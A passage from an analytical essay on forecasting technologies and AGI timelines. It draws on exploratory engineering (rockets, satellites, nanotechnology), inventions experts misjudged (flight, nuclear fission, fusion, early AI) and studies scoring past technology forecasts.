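Here *Δv* is the speed the rocket gains, *v_e* is the speed at which exhaust leaves the engine, *m₀* is the rocket's mass with all its propellant and *m₁* is its mass after the propellant is burned. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so adding propellant soon becomes a poor way to gain speed. Doubling the exhaust speed doubles the speed gained, but a rocket with a mass ratio (*m₀*/*m₁*) of 10 would need a ratio of 100 to get the same result from propellant alone.

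Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second. Some 7.8 of this is the speed of the orbit itself, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and a simple powder perhaps 1. The mass ratios they need are

$$e^{9.4/4.4} \approx 8.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{9.4/1} \approx 12{,}000$$

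The hydrogen rocket is about 88% propellant at launch, which leaves 12% for tanks, engines and cargo. Building such a rocket is difficult but conceivable. The powder rocket would need about 12 tonnes of powder for every kilogram that reached orbit, and that kilogram would have to include the rocket's casing, so better workmanship could not have made it work.

An engineer could go further and calculate on paper, without a working rocket, how much cargo one could carry to orbit. If tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, a 100-tonne hydrogen rocket would burn 88 tonnes of propellant, and nearly 9 of the remaining 12 tonnes would be tanks and engines, leaving about 3 tonnes for cargo. Splitting the work equally between two stages and dropping the first when it is empty would raise the cargo to almost 8 tonnes. The arithmetic also shows that the assumed weight of the tanks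 and engines matters most. If they weighed a seventh as much as the propellant instead of a tenth, the single-stage rocket could not reach orbit even without cargo.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation couldn't be used to predict when a rocket would reach space. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho count 41 years from his paper to the first rocket that reached outer space, in 1944. The first satellite followed 13 years later.

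Tsiolkovsky's calculation also didn't settle how rockets would reach orbit. The rocket that launched the first satellite burned kerosene, not hydrogen. Chemists later developed solid fuels with exhaust speeds of around 2.7 kilometres per second, which cut the mass ratio to about 33, and in 1961 a rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. The calculation was right about gunpowder but couldn't cover fuels that nobody had invented. Such a calculation can show that one method would work, but showing that no other method will is much harder.

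Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, did something similar in 1945 for communications satellites. The farther a satellite is from the Earth, the longer it takes to go round. At a height of about 36,000 kilometres it takes as long as the Earth takes to turn, so a satellite above the equator stays over one spot. Three of them, spaced evenly, could relay radio, telephone and television signals almost anywhere. The first such satellite was launched about 19 years later.

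Clarke correctly predicted the satellites' orbit and function, but he pictured stations with crews living aboard, and the real satellites were small and unmanned. He also suggested that such satellites were perhaps half a century away. He knew how the system would work in more detail than anyone now knows how a superintelligence would, yet his date was about thirty years too late.

### Drexler's nanotechnology

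Drexler applied the same method to manufacturing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the more technical *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that machines could build objects by moving individual molecules into place, a process now known as atomically precise manufacturing. The results he claimed for it, as listed by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, include a computer that performs 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt and a production system that could double the stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

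Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley objected that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. He said the fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make. Neither man could settle the matter by experiment, because nobody had built the device.

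Other critics dismiss the whole approach as computer-aided armchair speculation, according to WordDisk's *Exploratory engineering*. They also point out that many of the molecular designs depend on an "assembler breakthrough", meaning the first machine that can put molecules together as the designs require. Rocket engineers were waiting for better metalwork and larger engines, which industry was improving anyway, whereas Drexler's designs depend on a new kind of tool, and people disagree about whether anyone can make the first one.

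The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes the timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that physical law allows full nanotechnology but is little guide to how fast anyone will get there, and warns that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance." Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

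His own guess was that the field had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace the rest would take about 60 to 240 more years, which he gives as one to three centuries. The estimate depends almost entirely on the percentage, which it isn't clear how anyone would measure. One of his readers objected that it also assumes human minds will do all the work, when sophisticated machine intelligence could speed it up.

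Some optimists made the mistake Hanson describes. *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, a 1997 MIT Technology Review article by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, says that theoretical and computational models provide assurance that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law. It also says the products are probably a few decades away. The models supported the first claim but gave no evidence about when the products would arrive. Almost three decades later, nobody has built the manufacturing system Merkle described.

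### What AI lacks by comparison

Tsiolkovsky knew roughly what speed a rocket had to reach and how energetic the available fuels were, and he had an equation connecting the two. AI forecasters have good measurements of effective compute, which is the equivalent of fuel. They also have scaling laws, but none that predicts the ability to do original research from compute. Nor does anyone have a figure for superintelligence that corresponds to the 9.4 kilometres per second a rocket needs to reach orbit.

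The calculations for AIXI are more like the one for gunpowder. They rule out trying every possible program, but they don't show how much computing a cleverer method would need.

Brain emulation comes closest to Tsiolkovsky's kind of argument, but Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power it needs span a factor of ten million. Tsiolkovsky's mass ratios for reaching orbit, which made hydrogen look promising and gunpowder hopeless, differed by a factor of only about 1,400. With uncertainty as large as Sandberg and Bostrom's, he couldn't have said whether hydrogen was any better than gunpowder.

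AI developers are better placed than Tsiolkovsky in another respect. Although they lack a theory like his, they have factories that can build their machines, and he had none. They can train a new model in months and see what it does, whereas nobody in 1903 could learn anything about orbital flight by launching a hundred rockets and keeping the best.

### What superintelligence might invent

People who expect superintelligence soon often also predict that it would quickly invent technologies that now belong to science fiction. Cotra, whose estimates of AI's effect on research appeared in the previous section, has written that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or "near-light-speed spacecraft" within a year or two of starting to advance technology by themselves. Others add Dyson spheres, vast collections of solar panels around a star that capture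 most of its light.

The no-route problem arises here again, because nobody can describe either the machine these forecasters expect or the methods they expect it to find. Denain and Ho divide the argument into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that automating AI research would soon produce AI far beyond human experts. The second is that enough such AIs could build these technologies within a couple of years, which assumes that a shortage of very capable workers is the main thing holding technology back. They complain that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult each technology is to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing it.

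They propose that some researchers try to fill the gap, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can operate. One could assume, for instance, that each can replace a human remote worker and needs one high-end Nvidia chip to run.
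3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Some object that people have already done this. Denain and Ho reply that most existing work measures something else. Economists ask how much AI would raise economic growth, but knowing that world output would grow a hundredfold wouldn't be enough to determine whether people could upload their brains or travel to the stars. Others point to nature, where fruit fly populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but it is weak evidence that AI-run factories would, since a sceptic can always choose a slower comparison.

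The closest precedents are works of exploratory engineering. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for dismantling planets, worked through the physics, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Denain and Ho know of only one public example that also includes explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

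How soon a Dyson sphere could be built depends heavily on that doubling time. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. Growing from human use to the Sun's full output takes about 44 doublings, which is less than four years at one a month and 44 years at one a year. But only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, so after the first 13 doublings the growth would have to continue in space, with factories that mine and launch their own materials. Binder's figure for solar panels on Earth may not hold there. Anyone who predicts that a Dyson sphere would soon follow superintelligence has to estimate both how long AI would take to design those factories and how long the factories would take to double.

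Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho answer that a lower bound on what it could do is still useful. Researchers could ask what a billion AIs would achieve if each were at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If they could show that these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs probably could not do it, smarter ones still might. Denain and Ho think a negative result would at least show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

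The hardest objection for them to answer is that the future is too uncertain for any of this to be informative. They reply with the examples of Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites, but admit that they chose these to illustrate their point. They write that the picture "might look far less rosy" if people could see all the failed attempts. One of those may be Tsiolkovsky's 1895 idea of a tower reaching the height at which Clarke later placed his satellites. Engineers have since replaced the tower with a hanging cable in their designs. The physics of the cable is well understood, but more than 130 years after Tsiolkovsky's idea, nobody has made one that is strong and long enough.

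Denain and Ho also point out that their task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because it is more about showing that a plausible path exists, given enough resources, than about predicting when anyone will follow it. This fairly defends their first two steps. But the third step can require estimating a length of time, which Tsiolkovsky didn't calculate and Clarke guessed wrongly. Researchers could give a range for each stage, and for stages such as growing crystals or flying to Mercury they could base it on known physics. For a stage that depends on an idea nobody has had, they would face Popper's problem again, even if the inventor were an AI. MacIntyre argued in 1981 that computers able to simulate human behaviour would be just as unable as people to predict radically new concepts.

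## Famous inventions that experts did not see coming

People have misjudged when a discovery would come even when they were about to make it themselves. The best-known use of this fact in the AI debate is Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In it, he argues against postponing work on AI safety until AGI is visibly close, because no sign short of AGI itself will convince everyone. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began filling a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that fire alarms get people out of buildings mainly by letting them leave without looking foolish, and that AI will never have such an alarm.

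Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to build something feels much the same to an expert two years before its invention as fifty years before, so the feeling is little help in predicting the date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky notes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, so he doesn't claim that an invention is near because it looks distant.

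### Flight

The Wright brothers spent the summer of 1901 testing a large glider on the North Carolina coast. It set a distance record of 389 feet but produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. There are three versions of what Wilbur said afterwards about when people would fly. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him recalling his prediction that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". In a speech in Paris in November 1908, according to Great Aviation Quotes, he said his prediction had been fifty years. Orville remembered him saying a thousand years, a figure that Mississippi State University suggests grew in the retelling, but Time prints it as Wilbur's own words. Yudkowsky's essay uses fifty years, while *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, uses a thousand.

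Wilbur's two versions agree fairly well, since he was 34 and Orville 30, and both would have been very old in fifty years. But all three accounts are recollections from after the brothers had flown, when a failed prediction made a good story. Wilbur also told his Paris audience that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had made no predictions since. But in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter from January of the same year, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel the following year, though he steered by twisting his wings, as the Wrights did. Wilbur also recalled in the letter that three of their French rivals had once expected France to surpass the Wrights within three months, and two years had passed since then.

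The brothers were missing much less in 1901 than Wilbur's remark suggests. Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* is the wing area in square feet and *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour. *C_L* compares the wing with a flat plate held square to the wind, and *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, gives the pressure on that plate. Engineers had used 0.005 for *k* since the eighteenth century. The 1901 wings had an area of 290 square feet, and a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal gave a *C_L* of about 0.55 at a shallow angle. In a 17-mile-an-hour wind the formula therefore promised about 230 pounds of lift, roughly the weight of the glider with Wilbur aboard.

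That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and measured the lift of dozens of small model wings. By mid-December, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they had found that Lilienthal's table was largely right and Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. Their own value was about 0.0033, which lowers the predicted lift to about 150 pounds. They had also applied Lilienthal's figures to wings with proportions different from his, and his wing curve proved inefficient. So within four months of Wilbur's remark, they had most of the data they needed to design a working wing. They made over a thousand flights with their 1902 glider, some of them longer than 600 feet.

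Engine weight, another old obstacle, was already disappearing. Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), a lecture to engineers in Chicago a few weeks after the bad summer, opens with an introduction by Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised the brothers. Chanute said that the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that this had changed greatly since. The engine the Wrights built for their 1903 aeroplane weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Chanute had also watched the 1901 glides and told the brothers that nobody had ever done better. He was far more hopeful than Wilbur after seeing much the same evidence, so Wilbur's pessimistic remark may reflect his mood more than the state of the field.

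IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes an editorial that the *New York Times* ran on 9 October 1903, two days after an aeroplane built by the scientist Samuel Langley had failed. The writer supposed that evolution might take a thousand years to make a good flyer out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand if the bird had none. Mathematicians and mechanics might then need "from one million to ten million years" to build a flying machine. The writer did not explain why engineers would take a thousand times as long as evolution. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Wilbur Wright had already described their gliding in two public lectures, but the writer judged the field by its most conspicuous failure, Langley's.

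The eminent astronomer Simon Newcomb had studied more seriously whether people could fly long distances, and he was also wrong. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, a report on a long-distance flight in 1911, quotes his claim to have a complete demonstration that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could make this possible. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of an aeroplane gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. This does limit how far a given design can be enlarged, but designers could also use lighter structures, stronger engines and higher speeds.

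Flight also developed faster than its inventors imagined. In a 1923 radio message quoted by Today in Science History, Orville Wright said that no one in 1903 could have imagined thousands of aeroplanes fighting in the air within fifteen years.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933, Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at a target. A proton that broke up a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, dozens of times its own energy. But far fewer than one proton in a million broke up a nucleus, so the experiments returned less than a ten-thousandth of the energy put in. Rutherford was right about this method but wrong to extend his conclusion to all others.

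The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and thought of a different method within weeks. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more nuclei, and so on. The number of reactions after *n* rounds would be

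$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

where *N₀* is the starting number and *k* is now the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. Below 1 the process dies out, and above 1 it grows. Szilard patented the idea without knowing which element would work. He spent years looking, and in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) the historian Richard Rhodes recounts that on 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, suggesting that it be withdrawn. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

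Szilard's case is a better example for Yudkowsky than the one Yudkowsky chose. Szilard had the right idea, worked on it for five years, and gave up just as other people found the missing element.

Yudkowsky's figure of 90% for Fermi's doubt comes from a conversation in early 1939 that Szilard later recalled and Rhodes retells. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that somebody could make a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it. The 90% follows from Fermi's answer, but it makes him sound more settled than he was. He had known about fission for only a few weeks, and nobody had yet measured how many neutrons it released. By mid-March, Fermi's and Szilard's separate teams at Columbia University had both found about two per fission, and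 Fermi was soon trying to build a reactor. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that net power from fission was fifty years off, but admits that he did not keep the source.

The remaining questions were whether enough neutrons would survive in ordinary uranium, and then how to obtain enough pure material. The reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942 contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Its *k* was 1.0006, just enough for the reaction to grow.

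The If Anyone Builds It website uses this history to argue that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. Szilard could not have said in his 1939 letter warning the American government about nuclear weapons that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. But the letter, which Albert Einstein signed, did give a rough date for the first chain reaction, calling it "almost certain" in "the immediate future". It was achieved three years and four months later. Some physicists could make a useful forecast once they knew the method and had the key measurement, but nobody could have done so in the autumn of 1938.

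### Ignorance and dismissal

Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Szilard in 1938 did not know how to achieve what they were working on, which was flight for Wright and a nuclear chain reaction for Szilard. The *Times* and Newcomb dismissed flight with little idea how far the people working on it had got. In October 1903, anyone could have got a better forecast of flight by asking the Wrights, but before Christmas 1938 nobody Szilard could have asked knew that uranium would work.

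Sutskever was working on the problem himself, as Wilbur Wright had been, when he said in 2025 that nobody knew how to build the systems he wanted. An outside critic who says in 2026 that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligent AI is also making a claim about what companies have kept secret. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says that the people who know most determine when an invention arrives, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Insiders can still fail, as Langley did when his government-funded flying machine fell into the Potomac.

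How quickly experts can change their minds about an invention also depends on what is missing. The Wrights needed correct measurements of lift, and Fermi needed to know how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. A few people with modest equipment could make either measurement in months, so an expert's view could reverse just as quickly. Some other inventions have needed far more than a measurement, even when their builders thought they knew how to make them.

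### Forecasts that came too early

Fusion power would join light nuclei together, as the Sun does, instead of splitting heavy ones. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a method of releasing fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades". He had good reasons. The United States had exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, and laboratories in several countries were already trying to hold hot gas in magnetic fields. The British engineer John Lawson had also worked out how well such a machine must perform. In its modern form, for the easiest fuel, his condition is roughly

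$$n\,T\,\tau \ge 3\times10^{21}$$

where *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts and *τ* is the time in seconds for which the gas holds its heat. A gas with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, at about 170 million degrees (*T* = 15), would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

This was as exact a goal as Tsiolkovsky had for reaching orbit, and researchers also had designs for machines that might meet it. But they did not know how hot gas behaves in a magnetic field. The gas leaked out far faster than they expected, through instabilities and turbulence that they discovered as they built each new machine. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion target to which its lasers had delivered 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Seventy-one years after Bhabha's prediction,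 no commercial power station runs on fusion.

Fusion researchers often blame the delay on a lack of funding. A 1976 American government plan set out several funding levels and concluded that the lowest might never produce a practical reactor. Actual spending later fell below even that level. Low funding may explain much of the delay since the 1970s, but the twenty years Bhabha had predicted were already over when the plan appeared.

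In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". He thought the basic methods already existed. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. They had also written one that solved puzzles by repeatedly choosing a step that reduced the difference between its current state and its goal. Such programs searched through possible steps, using rules of thumb to ignore unpromising ones.

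However, the number of possible steps grows very fast. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means checking about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means checking more than two trillion. Programmers eventually found good enough rules of thumb for chess, but nobody could write adequate ones for recognising a chair or following a conversation. Progress on those tasks came decades later, from networks that learned from data. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and 41 years later machines still cannot do all the work that people do.

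Simon's forecast is a reason not to trust AI companies just because they say they know how to build AGI. He was as well informed as anyone, and he was wrong by decades. Today's evidence is better than his in one respect, because current models do a lot of commercially useful work, while he was extrapolating from puzzles and short proofs. But people could still make his mistake of assuming that a method that works on some problems will work on the rest.

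### How the cases were chosen

Selection bias is the error of picking cases in a way that favours one conclusion. People remember Wilbur Wright's despair because he flew two years later. Many other experimenters must have gone home from a failed test and said, correctly, that people would not fly in their lifetime, but nobody quotes them. Anyone who collects stories of surprising inventions will find many experts who saw no method shortly before one appeared, because that is what made the inventions surprising.

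The table sets the famous cases beside some that people cite less often. The last two columns describe what happened after the year given.

| What leading people thought | Arrived within about ten years | Took much longer, or has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| They saw no workable method | Powered flight (1901), nuclear reactor (1938) | Powered flight (1700), a drug that halts human ageing (1950) |
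| They had a method, or most of one | Moon landing (1961) | Fusion power (1955), machines that do any human work (1965) |

The historical reply uses examples from the top left of the table, while people who think AI is overhyped usually use examples from the bottom right. Flight appears twice in the top row because people lacked a workable method for centuries before 1901. Anyone who inferred from this that flight was distant would have been right in nearly all of those years and wrong only in the last few, which are the ones people write about.

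Selection bias barely weakens Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that an invention *can* look distant to its own makers shortly before it arrives. One sound example is enough to show that, and he has at least one. The bias is a bigger problem for his statement that this happens "very often", because two or three famous cases can't show how often something happens. Someone would have to list technologies in advance and then count how many arrived. The next section covers attempts to score forecasts this way.

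Yudkowsky also argues that people who hesitate to say what AI won't do within two years should not be confident about ten. At a conference, he heard a panel of AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off, and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other said programs would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Within months a program reached about 70%. The two-year forecast held, but a program passed 90% later in 2019.

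This is a good but imperfect test of a confident sceptic. Whether AI will pass a particular test can depend on a trick that somebody finds next month. A forecast about AGI covers many abilities at once, and the average of many uncertain things is often easier to predict than any one of them. So someone could reasonably doubt that all the missing pieces will be found within ten years without knowing which will be found first.

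### A dispute about history

If the facts about AI don't determine which past invention it resembles, people may be choosing examples that suit what they already believe about technology. Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, make a version of this argument in *Making AI Inevitable*. They contend that prominent disputes about AI's future are better understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change than about the machines. They divide the disputants into transformationalists, who think AI will profoundly alter society, and skeptics, who doubt it. They argue that people in both camps have to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially.

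In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a general law of accelerating progress, extrapolating from the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that the rate of progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but that new technologies take over from old ones and keep overall growth exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that overall growth probably follows an S-curve too. It is hard to tell from past data who is right, because the simplest S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. When it has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below that exponential.

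Modis's curves have failed too. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising, though they note that Modis offered his prediction as an illustration. They also doubt that growth will speed up, citing economists' estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

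Fisher and Severini's argument explains why Yudkowsky and a fusion sceptic can look at the same AI models and form opposite expectations. It is less convincing as an account of the whole debate, because Cotra and Naam disagree about how strongly AI's improvements feed back into AI research, and a few more years of measurements could show which of them is closer to right. Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden of proof on people who expect AGI soon, because they think this view must assume that exponential growth will continue. But a few more years of growth might be enough to reach AGI, even if the curve then flattened. A sceptic who says AGI is fifty years away also relies on a theory of technological history, usually that the remaining problems are more like fusion than like the lift of a wing.

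Fisher and Severini add that a belief about when a technology will arrive can change when it does. If enough powerful competitors think AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it and may make it inevitable. Nuclear weapons followed this pattern. Szilard warned of a German bomb, and fear of one helped persuade the American government to spend about two billion dollars on building its own by 1945. Fusion power never had a wartime rivalry or a comparable surge in funding. AI companies now compete intensely and have enormous budgets, so the effort going into AI is more like the bomb project than like fusion, regardless of which one AI's remaining problems resemble.

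## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Few people have scored every item in an old list of technology forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead. Richard Albright did this in 2002 for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored the predictions of three science fiction writers, and the programmer Dan Luu scored those of several professional futurists. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored predictions about warfare in 2020. They also report a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues tested whether forecasters had predicted the right year.

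| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* (Albright) | 33 | Eight judges, on average, say it has happened | About 45% |
| Non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Arb Research) | Mostly 30 or more | Clearly right, ignoring near misses and ambiguous cases | About half for Asimov and Clarke, 35% for Heinlein |
| Predictions by Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon (Luu) | Up to about 30 | True exactly as written | 7%, 3% and 10% |
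| 81 military technologies (Kott and Perconti) | 20 to 30 | A working system exists somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Dated technology forecasts (Fye and colleagues) | 11 or more | It happens close to the predicted year | 14% |

Measured accuracy ranges from 3% to 76%, too widely to provide a rule of thumb. Some of the difference is due to the forecasters, and much of it to how their forecasts were scored.

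### Why the scores differ so much

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Albright's eight judges rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it had not happened yet, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters were thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, so a forecast could count as accurate even if half the judges gave it a 1 and the other half said it had not happened yet. Cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence were among the worst.

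Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, finds it hard to say whether 45% is good, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected of the same 100 items. Kahn and Wiener did badly if most experts would have got 60% right, but very well if most would have got 20%. Such baselines are rare. Kott and Perconti mention a small study with a rough one. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years and the other nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

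Muehlhauser is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They called the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought that each item on the first list was more than 83% likely. On that reading, more than 80 of the 100 should have come true. Muehlhauser admits that the book is ambiguous about how far Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything, but he thinks this is the most natural interpretation.

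Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb's work because he wanted a record from people who are not famous for their predictions. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "big three" of science fiction. Arb found about a third of their non-fiction, extracted hundreds of predictions and rated how hard each had been to make. Karnofsky is impressed that Asimov got about half right, since many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. He thinks less of Clarke's correct predictions and much less of Heinlein's, several of which were very safe, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it. Karnofsky considers the three records respectable for people who put little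 effort into forecasting, and he expects more careful work to do better.

Luu thinks Karnofsky scores the predictions too generously. Arb had a middle category for ambiguous statements and near misses, and Karnofsky left the whole category out of his calculation. Luu would leave out the ambiguous statements but count near misses as misses. If a writer had 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule would give an accuracy of 50% and Luu's would give 40%. Luu also thinks many of the predictions Arb marked as clearly right should not have been scored.

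One of these is a 1983 passage in which Asimov predicted that by 2019 the consequences of waste and pollution would be "more apparent and unbearable" and people would be trying harder to deal with them. He also hoped that technology would by then be helping to reverse the damage. Arb marked this "unambiguously right", and it does describe 2019 fairly well, since nearly every government had signed a climate agreement by then and many people thought it too weak. Luu declines to score predictions like this because they don't specify how far an existing trend will continue. It is hard to name an outcome that would have made Asimov wrong. A third scorer might even mark the passage wrong, since the air in many rich cities was much cleaner in 2019 than in 1983.

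Grading decisions like this one can change a forecaster's score considerably. If a writer got 50 of 100 predictions right, and 20 of those successes were as vague as Asimov's, leaving them out would lower the score to 30 out of 80, or about 38%. Luu shows the same effect with nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made about the software industry in 2004. Read as written, 4.5 of them came true, but Yegge would get seven or eight with credit for getting the general direction right.

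The gap between claimed and measured accuracy is much wider for Kurzweil, who said that 86% of his predictions were correct or essentially correct. One of his business partners repeated the claim and cited a Wikipedia list as support. Luu checked that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions that could be scored had come true as written.

Luu concedes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would still score well above the professional futurists, so stricter marking explains only part of the difference. Luu blames the futurists' habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. People with deep knowledge of their own field did better, including Yegge and the heads of Microsoft in the early 1990s. However, Luu chose these forecasters from memory, knowing that they had done well. Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, also had inside knowledge,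 but he saw no chance of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

Forecasters can also score well by being cautious. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his recorded bets, mostly by betting against people who had made unlikely claims. Luu points out that someone with this strategy will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is a good reason to listen when he bets against something, but it is little help in predicting what the world will look like in 30 years.

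### The military forecasts

Kott and Perconti were the chief scientist and the director of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. They took their 81 forecasts from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was for sale or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide adoption by armies, because that often depends on whether there is a war.

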